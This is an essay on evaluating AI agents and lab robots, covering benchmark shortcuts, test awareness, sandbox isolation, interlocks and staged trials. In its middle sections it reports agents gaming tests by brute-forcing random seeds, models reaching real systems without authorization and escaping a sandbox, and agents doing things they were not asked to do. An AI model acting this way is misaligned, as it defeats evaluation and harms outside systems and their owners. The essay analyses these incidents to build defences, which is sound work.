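where the first score includes the shortcut and the second comes from a comparison without it. In the five cases where they had a suitable comparison, G ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest gap was for Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. The largest came from a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty submission. These are individual cases, and the average effect across all the benchmarks could be much smaller.

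Some shortcuts are hard to spot because the agent's work looks ordinary. In one of several examples that Shao and colleagues constructed to test their method, an agent had to make repeated choices with uncertain payoffs. The test generated its random events from a starting number, or seed, and the agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round. The agent could then predict the best choice in every later round.

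In another task, agents had to work out which variables in a dataset caused which others. The software that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. An agent that used this order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 without inferring the direction of cause and effect from the data. Neither agent had opened a forbidden file.

Whether a shortcut matters to a delegator depends on the environment where the agent will be used. A laboratory that needs a buffer recipe can use a published one the agent finds, but that success is weak evidence that the agent could devise a recipe if none had been published.

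Developers can remove many shortcuts by varying the random seeds, keeping answers and hidden variables out of the agent's reach, and checking that an empty or invalid submission fails. They need to check for shortcuts again when the agent changes, because a stronger agent may find one that earlier agents missed.

### Agents that take the setting for a test

The objection to the fourth premise is that an agent may act differently when it takes its surroundings for a test. Let r be the share of runs in which the agent treats the setting as real. If it succeeds at rate a in those runs and at rate b in the others, then

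success in use − success in the test = (r_use − r_test) × (a − b)

The difference disappears if the agent is equally likely to treat test runs and real runs as real, or if it behaves the same way whichever it thinks it is in. Suppose an agent checks the label on every bottle in 99% of the runs it treats as tests and 90% of the runs it treats as real. If it treats 20% of test runs and 90% of real runs as real, it will check every label in 97.2% of test runs and 90.9% of real runs.

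Evaluators can't observe r directly, and what an agent writes about its situation may not be enough to determine it. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but there was. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. According to Anthropic, it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged.

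Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of the same evidence without the earlier conversation, those copies were much more likely to see them as signs that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

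The company then built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right and might have stopped in a real setting, but Mythos 5 had made the same statement while connected to the real internet. The test therefore can't establish what the newer models would do in a real environment, and Anthropic is cautious about generalizing from it.

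Making a test more realistic wouldn't solve every problem of this kind. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Researchers replayed moments from that run with different clues added and measured how often the model continued to interact with the company's system:

| Clue added | Runs in which the model continued |
|---|---|
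| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company's web domain was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The model's behaviour changed when it received clear information about permission, but evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. In its August report, Anthropic therefore advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open by mistake.

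### When test environments reach live systems

The evaluators in these incidents assumed that their test environments were isolated. That assumption needs separate evidence, and it failed in different ways at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

In July, OpenAI models taking a security test escaped their sandbox, the isolated computing environment where they ran. They reached the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, the AI model-sharing site. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the models escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandbox was allowed to use.

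Anthropic's models had an open internet connection, so they did not need to break out of the test environment. Anthropic traced the connection to a misunderstanding with the outside company that had built the environment. The August report adds that Anthropic had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

The absence of reported escapes is weak evidence that a test environment is sealed. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent with forbidden internet access, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

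Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around data access restrictions. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

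Before each test, evaluators can check for connections left open by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment. Finding weaknesses in a closed boundary requires a different check. Anthropic recommends asking the model itself to try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. It also recommends monitoring that can stop a run in progress, because checks done beforehand may miss unknown flaws.

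Evaluators should also make sure that the task is possible. In the OpenAI test, the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in the messages they left for one another during the incident. A laboratory that tests its purchasing agent with a fake supplier should therefore make sure that the fake catalogue lists the buffer as in stock. If it doesn't, the agent may look for another supplier and could reach a real one through a gap in the isolation.

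Stronger isolation can make a test less realistic. A purchasing agent without web access doesn't encounter the changing prices, pop-ups and anti-bot checks of a live shop. Anthropic has called for wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. For the buffer order, the laboratory can test the whole purchase with the fake supplier, then let the agent look up the product at the real one with a key that lets it read prices but not place orders.

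## Physical measurement and interlocks in robots and laboratories

Unlike a simulator, a real plate has no record of how much liquid each well holds, so the laboratory has to measure it. When an agent reports that it has filled 96 wells with 100 microlitres of buffer each and that the experiment can go ahead, it is making three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for the buffer plate | What could still be wrong |
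|---|---|---|
| Execution: the device carried out the command | Position sensors on the arm and a pressure sensor in the pipette | The volume in the wells |
| Measurement: the reading is valid | A recent calibration of the balance or plate reader | What the reading means for the experiment |
| Conclusion: the plate is fit for the experiment | A test of the liquid itself and results from control wells | Any cause that nobody tested for |

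A command may never reach the device. *APEXA* (2026) describes agents that process data at a synchrotron, a facility that produces intense X-rays. A text-only gateway between the model and its tools can silently drop a request, so the agent may report a result from an analysis that never ran.

A command can also reach the device and have almost no effect. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that told a microscope's motor to take 6,000 steps. The researchers compared the positions of surface defects before and after, and found that the motor had moved only about 6.5 nanometres because it had jammed. The agent still finished its task, and an expert accepted its final image. Whether a command succeeds therefore doesn't prove whether the result is good.

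### Weighing the plate and reading each well

The 96 wells should hold 9.6 millilitres in total, which weighs about 9.6 grams because the buffer is mostly water. A technician can weigh the plate before and after filling. If its weight rises by only 9.5 grams, about 100 microlitres are missing. One well may be empty, ten wells may each be 10 microlitres short, or every well may be short by about 1 microlitre. The weight gain is about the same in all three cases, but only the last is likely to be harmless. The total could also be correct with one well empty if another well received a double dose.

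A dye can show which wells are short. The technician fills a test plate with dyed buffer, and a plate reader shines light vertically through each well. For a straight-sided well, the absorbance (a measure of how much light the liquid absorbs) is

A = εcV / a

where ε is how strongly the dye absorbs light, c is its concentration, V is the volume and a is the area of the well. If the dye is evenly mixed, a well that reads 10% below the others holds about 10% less liquid. The curved surface of the liquid also affects the reading, so the technician needs to know how much readings vary between wells with equal volumes.

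If the dye is 5% more concentrated than its label states, every volume will look 5% too large. Combining the two instruments avoids this problem. The balance gives the total volume, and the dye gives each well's share of it:

Vᵢ = V_total × Aᵢ / (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₉₆)

The dye's concentration cancels out. But the dye might spoil the real experiment, so this method only shows how the robot performed on a test plate. A tip could still get blocked on the next plate, where the laboratory may have only the balance to rely on.

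### Instruments that share a fault

Calibration means comparing an instrument's readings with a known reference. Suppose a laboratory's balance reads 5% too high, and a technician uses it to calibrate the robot's pipette. The technician adjusts the pipette until the balance shows 9.6 grams for a full plate, but each well then holds only about 95 microlitres instead of 100. If the technician later checks a plate on the same balance, it will show 9.6 grams again, so the check will miss the error.

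A second balance won't detect a weighing error if the technician calibrated both balances with the same faulty reference weight. Similarly, a plate reader won't detect an error in the robot's pipette if the technician used that pipette to prepare the reader's reference wells.

Repeating the measurement doesn't remove the error either. If an instrument has a constant bias b and random variation with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the average of n readings is

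b² + σ²/n

More readings shrink the second term but leave b² unchanged.

A shared fault can remove most of the benefit of a second instrument. Suppose each of two instruments misses 1% of bad plates. If their errors are independent, both miss the same bad plate once in 10,000 times. If half of each instrument's misses come from a shared faulty reference, both miss it about once in 200 times, 50 times as often. The laboratory should therefore check how each instrument was calibrated and use a reference weight from a different source for the second balance.

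It should also keep the calibration records. Singh and colleagues point out that if the sensor's calibration file is missing, even a complete record of contact forces may not support a claim of safe contact.

### Agents that run microscopes

Coscientist, a 2023 system, was an early example of an AI agent that planned and carried out laboratory chemistry experiments. Zhu and Cai treat such experiments as evidence that a procedure is feasible on a particular apparatus. The experiments provide little evidence about rare hazards, long unattended operation or other instruments.

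*Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, October 2025) describes a larger test, in which agents were given 100 tasks on a real atomic force microscope, an instrument that moves a sharp tip over a surface to measure properties such as height and friction. Four models, now several generations old, each attempted every task three times. A task counted as a success only if all three attempts succeeded.

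GPT-4o completed the most tasks, 65%, and GPT-3.5 the fewest, about 33%. GPT-4o succeeded on 88% of tasks that relied only on the instrument's documentation, but on 33% of tasks that required only image analysis. When every attempt is counted separately, 29% of GPT-4o's failed, mostly because it wrote faulty code. The failure rates were 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61% for Llama 3.3 and 67% for GPT-3.5. Claude had done better than GPT-4o on earlier written tests of materials science, so knowledge of the subject poorly predicted performance at the instrument.

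In 5.7% of its attempts, GPT-4o failed by departing from its instructions. In one case, the agent was supposed only to change the cantilever, the small arm that holds the tip, but it also moved the tip in potentially risky ways. In another, it was supposed to take an image and calculate friction, but it also did things nobody had requested. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking" and saw it in other models too. The final result was sometimes still correct.

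In a separate demonstration in the study, the agent tuned the microscope by comparing scans made in opposite directions over the same area. Their similarity rose from between 0.39 and 0.77 to more than 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. This comparison is useful for tuning, but it doesn't establish that the image is accurate. Both scans use the same tip and distance calibration, so a blunt tip or a wrong scale could distort both in the same way.

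Later agents have completed harder work. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to prepare the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which images individual atoms by measuring a tiny electric current. The operator can't see the end of the tip and has to infer its shape from the images. After training from a human expert, each model completed one run without further help, one in 71 minutes and the other in 116. An expert checked the raw images instead of relying on the agents' reports.

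The run with Claude Opus 5 shows why the agent needs to measure again after each action. The agent applied two identical voltage pulses to the tip, and the first made the tip worse while the second sharpened it. The prompt included the fact that the motor had jammed before this run, and the agent made small moves and checked each one. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, received the same prompt, ordered much longer moves and did not complete the task.

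The agents had more trouble with faults they didn't know about. When the researchers secretly installed a bent tip, the agent first claimed it could see the atomic lattice, which the operator rejected. The agent later noticed something was wrong and stopped after trying every procedure it had, but it never identified the bend. A human who took over couldn't get a fully resolved image either, so the available measurements may not have been enough to diagnose the fault.

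*Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026) tested agents on an X-ray microscope at the manufacturer Zeiss. The agents moved the instrument and calculated the imaging geometry fairly reliably because they called fixed software that used the instrument's calibration. They were least reliable at counting defects in the sample, because they had to write new analysis code each time. For the buffer plate, a laboratory can likewise have tested software convert dye readings to volumes, so that the agent doesn't have to write a formula for every run.

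The Zeiss study covered 105 agent configurations, 53 tests and 1,949 runs. Johnson and Abshire then trained a statistical model to predict which configurations would pass. Its AUROC was 0.78 for new configurations on familiar tests, but 0.55 on unfamiliar tests, which is little better than guessing. An agent's scores can therefore help qualify it for the benchmark's tasks, but they are weak evidence about a different task on the same microscope.

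### The A-Lab correction

A valid measurement can still lead to a wrong conclusion. At the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley that makes inorganic materials, robots mix and heat powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software compares the resulting diffraction pattern with those of known and predicted structures. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days.

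Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the materials was new. They were impressed by the robots and objected mainly to the interpretation of the diffraction patterns. Different structures can produce identical patterns, so even an excellent match doesn't prove that the predicted material is present. They thought two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share positions in the crystal at random, whereas the predicted versions had each element in its own position.

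Leeman and colleagues recommend checking whether known materials could explain a pattern before concluding that a new material has formed. Chemical analysis adds a different kind of evidence by measuring which elements are present and in what amounts. The laboratory's acidity reading has a similar limit to the pattern, because many buffers can have the same acidity and a correct reading doesn't show which one is in the bottle.

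In *Author Correction*, published in January, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the diffraction patterns by hand. They removed one compound that had mistakenly been included in the software's training data. Of the remaining 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and found the other four inconclusive from diffraction alone. The success rate therefore fell from 71% (41 of 58) to 63% (36 of 57). They also changed the claim of novelty, explaining that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

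The 36 identifications have better support now that reviewers have assessed the new analysis. But in the corrected paper, a target counts as made if either the ordered or a partly disordered version formed, so the 36 successes don't refute the objection that many of the materials were already known in disordered form. A success also doesn't mean that the A-Lab made a pure material, because many samples contained prominent by-products, according to the paper.

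### Interlocks, software limits and instructions

Good measurements reveal a mistake, but they don't necessarily prevent damage. An interlock is a device that physically prevents or halts a hazardous action when a condition is not met, whatever the software commands. The door switches in a microwave oven are an example. People sometimes use the word for weaker controls, so it helps to compare them on the liquid-handling robot:

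| Control | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | "Move the arm slowly when the cover is open" | The model misinterprets or ignores it |
| Software limit | The driver rejects speeds above a set value | A command takes another route, or the code has a bug |
| Interlock | Opening the cover cuts power to the motors | The switch sticks, or someone tapes it down |
| Emergency stop | A technician presses a red button | Nobody is there, or nobody reacts in time |

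An interlock responds automatically to a physical condition, while an emergency stop depends on a person noticing the danger. Neither verifies that the robot is dispensing the right liquid.

In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility in Illinois. They advise treating an agent as a fallible operator, never as the safety system. Limits on movement, speed and exposure should be in the device's firmware (its built-in software) or the facility's control system whenever possible, and otherwise in the code of the tools the agent calls. A request outside the limits should fail before it reaches the hardware, and a human operator must be able to override the agent immediately.

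A limit in the firmware still applies when a script bypasses the agent's tools and connects directly to the robot. Du and colleagues also recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway lets the agent read a chosen set of values and change only those the task requires, and the agent's code cannot lift this restriction.

Two legitimate commands can also conflict, for example if a technician's script moves the robot's arm while the agent is halfway through processing a plate. Du and colleagues therefore recommend a shared lock that lets only one user or program control the instrument at a time. The lock should expire safely if the program holding it crashes.

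Leutner, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab*, built a software limit of this kind for a microscope that images magnetic patterns. Separate software checks every command against fixed limits on values, step sizes, waiting times and pulse lengths before the command reaches the instrument. The check is the same whichever model sends the command. In one run, the agent sent a magnetic pulse that was within the limits but destroyed the patterns it was trying to shape, so limits that protect the instrument don't necessarily protect the sample. The agent noticed the loss and created the patterns again.

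Mandal and colleagues protected the atomic force microscope less directly. They withheld the documentation for critical operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, and told the agent to write code based only on the documentation it had. This reduces the chance of an accident, but blocking the commands would be safer because a model could still guess them or know them from elsewhere.

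Strict limits can also prevent useful actions. In the tunnelling microscope study, the usual remedy for a jammed motor was to raise the drive voltage. The agent's software could have done this, but the researchers had disabled that function for safety, so a person had to step in. The restriction is probably justified for a rare fault that could damage an expensive instrument. If the fault occurred every day, the laboratory could add a narrow command that raises the voltage only to a tested maximum.

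### Speed, force and separation limits for robots

A liquid handler usually works under a cover, but a laboratory may also use an industrial robot arm to carry plates between instruments near staff. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers these arms. Its 2025 revision added detailed requirements for robots that share a space with people, which were previously in a separate technical specification.

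One approach is to keep the robot far enough away that it can stop before reaching a person. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

S = vₕ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + dₛ + C

where vₕ is the person's speed, vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person, tᵣ is the time the system takes to react, and tₛ and dₛ are the robot's stopping time and distance. C allows for errors in measured positions and for how far someone can reach before the sensors detect them.

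Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot then takes 0.3 seconds and 7.5 centimetres to stop, and C is 20 centimetres. The minimum distance is then about 0.97 metres.

This calculation assumes that the robot will not suddenly speed up, although it doesn't require anyone to know the robot's path. If the robot can reach 1.5 metres per second and brakes at the same rate, the minimum distance rises to about 2.6 metres. A conventional program repeats movements that engineers can measure in advance, but a learned policy may choose an unexpectedly faster one. The laboratory can ensure that the assumption holds by having the robot's safety controller enforce a maximum speed and using that speed in the calculation.

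The other approach allows contact but limits its force and pressure. The limits depend on the part of the body and differ between a brief bump and a hand trapped against a bench. Engineers therefore need to identify which contacts could occur and measure or calculate the force and pressure of each. A learned policy makes this harder because it may put the arm in a position that nobody assessed. The tool also matters, since a sharp pipette tip can injure someone with a force that would be harmless from a padded arm.

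Both approaches protect people from the robot's movement, but they don't show that the robot will pick up the correct plate. A robot that moves slowly and gently can still spill the plate's contents.

### Overriding a learned policy

Learned policies can be sensitive to small changes in their surroundings. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested them on simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Modest changes, such as a different camera angle or starting position for the arm, reduced success from 95% to below 30% in some cases. Rewording the instructions made little difference, apparently because the policies often ignored them. These were simulated tests of 2025 policies, so they don't give a failure rate for a current robot. But they suggest that a laboratory should retest its robot after moving a camera, even if the software hasn't changed.

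Engineers can use a learned policy despite such failures by pairing it with a simple controller that they can fully analyse. The learned policy controls the robot during normal work. A monitor checks the robot's position and speed, and hands control to the simple controller before the robot reaches a dangerous state. This arrangement is often called a Simplex architecture.

Suppose the simple controller only has to brake the arm before it hits an obstacle. If the arm moves at speed v, the controller reacts in time t and the brakes slow the arm at rate k, the monitor has to act while the remaining distance is still at least

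vt + v²/(2k)

A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.05 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, travels about 9 centimetres before it stops.

The main advantage is that the safety argument depends on the monitor, the simple controller and the brakes, not on how the learned policy works. Developers can retrain the policy without repeating the whole analysis, provided the robot and its surroundings stay within the analysed conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer simple guards around an AI component for the same reason.

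Some objections concern what the monitor can detect. If the monitor and the learned policy share a camera, a badly placed camera can cause errors in both. A separate distance sensor would avoid that fault. The monitor also needs a precise definition of danger, such as "less than 9 centimetres from an obstacle". It can't easily check for "about to put the wrong buffer in the plate".

The safety margin can also prevent the robot from doing its task. A pipette tip has to enter wells whose centres are 9 millimetres apart, which is impossible with a 9-centimetre margin. Slowing the robot to 2 centimetres per second reduces the margin to about 1.1 millimetres, but the task takes longer. If the learned policy keeps approaching the limit, the monitor may interrupt it repeatedly and the robot may never finish the plate. Stopping can also cause harm, for example if sudden braking spills an open plate,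 so engineers have to analyse the simple controller's actions too.

These objections limit what an override controller can do, but it is still well suited to protecting the technician and the robot. Engineers can precisely define the dangers of collision, excessive speed and excessive force, and can often measure them with a separate sensor. The volumes in the wells and the identity of the liquid still need their own measurements.

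## Staged trials and how many runs they need

Measuring one plate of buffer shows whether that plate is good. A laboratory that wants to let an agent run its liquid-handling robot alone needs to know how often the agent would fill a bad one. A staged trial can answer this safely. It is a sequence of tests in which the agent's authority grows only after it meets criteria that someone set in advance. Each stage needs five parts. When the agent first controls the real robot, the laboratory might write them like this:

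| Part | Setting for the first real plates |
|---|---|
| Entry condition | The agent has passed its simulated tests, and a technician has checked the robot's interlocks |
| Limits on authority | One robot, dyed water only, with a technician present |
| Measurements | The weight of every plate, the dye reading of every well and a log of every command |
| Stopping rule | Stop at once if the arm touches anything unexpected or the agent requests another liquid |
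| Criterion for moving on | At most one bad plate in 100 |

The stopping rule limits harm during the stage, while the criterion determines whether the agent may do more afterwards. An agent that spoils three plates does not advance to the next stage, even if it never triggers the stopping rule.

A demonstration has no such criterion. As Zhu and Cai point out, a single completed run shows that a task is feasible, but not how often the agent succeeds. The presenter may also have picked the best of several runs.

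A gradual product release can also lack a criterion for moving to the next stage. Suppose a company gives an agent to 1% of its customers on Monday, 10% on Friday and everyone a week later. If the company follows only this schedule, the release continues however badly the agent performs. It becomes a staged trial if the company measures errors and commits to pausing or reversing the release when they exceed a set level.

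### Success over repeated runs

If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the probability that k runs in a row all succeed is

pᵏ

An agent that gets each order right 95% of the time has a 66% chance of completing eight orders without a mistake. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to get each order right 99.4% of the time.

The time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Zhu and Cai argue that this success rate is too low for many uses, since an agent that succeeds half the time has a 0.4% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

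### What a clean record shows

An agent with no failures in a trial may still fail later. If it fails in a share q of runs, the chance of seeing n clean runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

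q ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

It takes about 3,000 clean runs to show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs. A clean trial gives an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 100 clean runs, the true rate could be zero, but the trial hasn't ruled out 3%.

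A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the laboratory would then need about 4,700 runs to support the same claim. Discarding the failed series and starting again would make it easier for an agent to pass by luck. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. Restarting the count is fair only if the laboratory has fixed the fault, because it is then testing a different system.

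A criterion that allows some failures can also pass an unreliable agent or fail a reliable one. With a limit of one bad plate in 100, an agent that spoils 5% of plates would pass about 4% of the time, but an agent that spoils only 1% would fail about a quarter of the time. A longer trial would reduce both errors.

At ten plates a day, 3,000 plates would take 300 working days, and the model would probably change before the trial ended. For harmless buffer, the laboratory may be satisfied with 300 clean plates and a bound of 1%. If a mistake could injure someone, the laboratory should rely on interlocks and other limits on harm, because it can't do enough runs to show that the agent itself is safe.

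### Runs that fail together

Both formulas assume that runs are independent, but failures often have a common cause. Suppose the robot fills 32 plates of 96 wells correctly. If wells failed independently, these 3,072 successes would put the failure rate below 0.1%. But the wrong bottle on the robot spoils all 96 wells of a plate at once. For that kind of fault, the laboratory has seen only 32 runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 9%.

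Failures also cluster in particular tasks. In Mandal and colleagues' microscope study, GPT-4o succeeded in 71% of its individual attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have succeeded in all three attempts on 36% of tasks. It did so on 65%, and on the remaining tasks it succeeded in only about a sixth of its attempts. That calculation therefore underestimated how many tasks the model could complete repeatedly, and the 71% average described few tasks well.

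More recent attack results show the same pattern. In Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Opus 5 with safeguards, the few prompt injections that succeeded affected only 4 of the 40 scenarios, whereas they would have affected about 12 if spread evenly.

Zhu and Cai report that an agent that sometimes completes a τ-bench task may be much less likely to complete it every time. A laboratory should therefore test many different tasks to learn what the agent can do, and repeat each one several times to learn which it can do consistently. If the number of runs is fixed, the laboratory should use more tasks to support a claim about varied work, and more repeats to support a claim about one monthly order.

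A long record without failures can become irrelevant when conditions change. In Chen and Wang's balloon test, 100 clean trials at the slow speed gave an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, but the same method always missed at twice that speed. A model update has a similar effect because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

### Stages for a robot

A laboratory can order the stages for a physical system so that each replaces one assumption with a test:

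| Stage | In the buffer task | What the laboratory no longer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | The agent reads logs and images from past plates and proposes the next step | That it can interpret real readings |
| Simulation | It fills virtual plates | That its choices still work when each one affects what happens next |
| Real software with a simulated plant | It sends commands through the laboratory's own driver to a virtual robot | That commands pass through the real software correctly and on time |
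| Real hardware with harmless materials | It fills real plates with dyed water | That the arm, tips and liquid behave as they do in the simulator |
| Supervised use | It fills plates for experiments while a technician watches | That real work resembles the tests, and that the buffer behaves like dyed water |
| Monitored use | It works alone, with alarms and checks on a sample of plates | That it succeeds without a technician ready to correct it |

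Engineers call the machine or process under control the "plant". Software-in-the-loop testing runs the real software against a simulated plant. Hardware-in-the-loop testing also includes some real devices. For example, an engineer might connect the liquid handler's actual controller to a computer that simulates the motors and sensors.

Singh and colleagues explain that these rigs produce logs of the messages between components, measurements of delays and records of how the system responds to faults. They describe a warehouse robot whose real controller and gripper work with a simulated warehouse. The tester varies the positions of objects and adds delays, and a safety relay stops the gripper if it presses too hard. Contact with people and untested combinations of delays remain risks after the test.

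The main advantage of staged trials is that engineers can produce a rare fault on demand. To test how the agent responds to a blocked pipette tip, they can send the controller a false pressure signal at the fortieth well and see whether the agent stops. They can repeat this hundreds of times without blocking a real tip. The test can't show whether a real blockage would produce that signal, so they still have to block a few tips on the robot.

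Later stages cost more per run, so the laboratory can afford fewer of them. It might simulate 3,000 plates overnight but fill only 100 real ones. If none failed, the 100 real plates would support an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. The laboratory couldn't add the simulated plates and claim 3,100 clean runs. The simulated plates could help lower that bound only if matched trials had shown that the simulator predicts real failures.

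An agent that fails at a late stage may have to go back several stages. If the laboratory changes the agent's instructions because the real buffer foams, the new instructions could also affect plates that don't foam. The cheapest way to find out is to repeat the simulated tests.

### Stages for online services and contractors

An agent that orders the buffer online can go through a similar sequence. It starts with a copy of the supplier's shop, where mistakes have no real consequences. Read-only access to the real shop then shows whether it can handle real prices, stock levels and pop-ups. Next it proposes orders that nobody carries out, and the manager compares each one with what the laboratory bought. After that it can take small, reversible actions, such as filling a basket or placing a $60 order that the supplier allows it to cancel. It gets a larger budget or a standing monthly order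 only after completing these stages.

In shadow mode, an agent runs on real cases but nobody acts on its answers. The Vietnamese bank in Tuan and Sanyal's paper used it for the agent that missed two sanctions matches. The agent also handled 27 customers correctly. If the bank had seen only those, it would have recorded no errors, but the upper bound on the error rate would still have been about 10%. Shadow mode can't reveal problems that begin after an order goes through, such as a declined card, so the stage with small real orders is still necessary.

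Small orders don't test the supplier's credit limit either, so the laboratory should treat a much larger budget as a new stage.

Tuan and Sanyal define four levels of autonomy, in which the agent suggests actions, plans work for approval, acts within limits and asks when unsure, or acts alone and reports afterwards. Their framework requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each successive level. This is a sensible design rule, but they leave the numbers to the engineers.

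A laboratory can test a contractor, whether a person or another company's agent, in much the same way. It might begin with a $20 order whose correct result it already knows, and pay only after checking the delivery. It could then allow larger orders while still checking some without warning. Twenty good orders would still leave an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate. The contractor also has a reason to behave well while orders are small and cut corners once they are large, so past performance is weaker evidence than it is for a machine. It may also change its model or staff without telling anyone. The contract should require notice of such changes and cap each order below what the laboratory can afford to lose.

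### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI in healthcare under temporary agreements that relax specified state rules. In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. As ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains, the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't cover severe acne. A physician's role changes as the number of patients grows:

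| Patients | Physician's role | Upper bound if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day | 0.6% |
| Later patients | Checks a sample every week | Depends on the size of the sample |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes the middle stage as covering 500 patients. If those are in addition to the first 100, the bound at the end of that stage is 0.5%.

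The bounds assume that the physician reviews every prescription and notices every error. If reviewers notice only a share d of errors, the bound after n patients becomes

3/(n × d)

If reviewers detect half of the errors (d = 0.5), 100 patients without a detected error would rule out only error rates above 6%. Reviewers who see the AI's choice before making their own may well miss some errors, as people did when approving agents' actions in the studies of human confirmation.

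If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 prescriptions, there would be a 95% chance that even an ideal review of the first 500 patients found none. The results would also apply only to adults with milder acne who chose to use the app, and they wouldn't support prescribing pills. A reviewer's approval doesn't show that the treatment worked.

A perfect record is unlikely anyway. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real cases. At exactly 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row would be under 2%. Since a disagreement isn't always an error, the pilot needs a rule for which disagreements count as errors.

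A staged trial also needs a pass mark, because an agent can reach its hundredth patient without performing well. ASCO AI in Oncology gives the number of patients for Nolla's stages but no pass marks. Utah's agreement with another company, Legion, has both, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Legion's AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the AI passes if they agree with more than 98% of its decisions. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, with a pass mark of more than 99%, and then check random samples every month.

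The first requirement allows four disagreements in 250. An AI with a true agreement rate of 98% would pass about 44% of the time, which makes this stage a fairly weak filter on its own. The second allows nine disagreements in 1,000, and the same AI would pass it only about 0.5% of the time. But by then its prescriptions would be reaching patients before anyone reviewed them.

A third pilot shows that stages can delay an AI's move to less supervision. Doctronic's AI also renews prescriptions, and physicians review its first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* notes that after about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase and nobody had reported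 a serious safety incident. A practitioner had to authorize every request, so this result reflects the physicians' work as well as the AI's.

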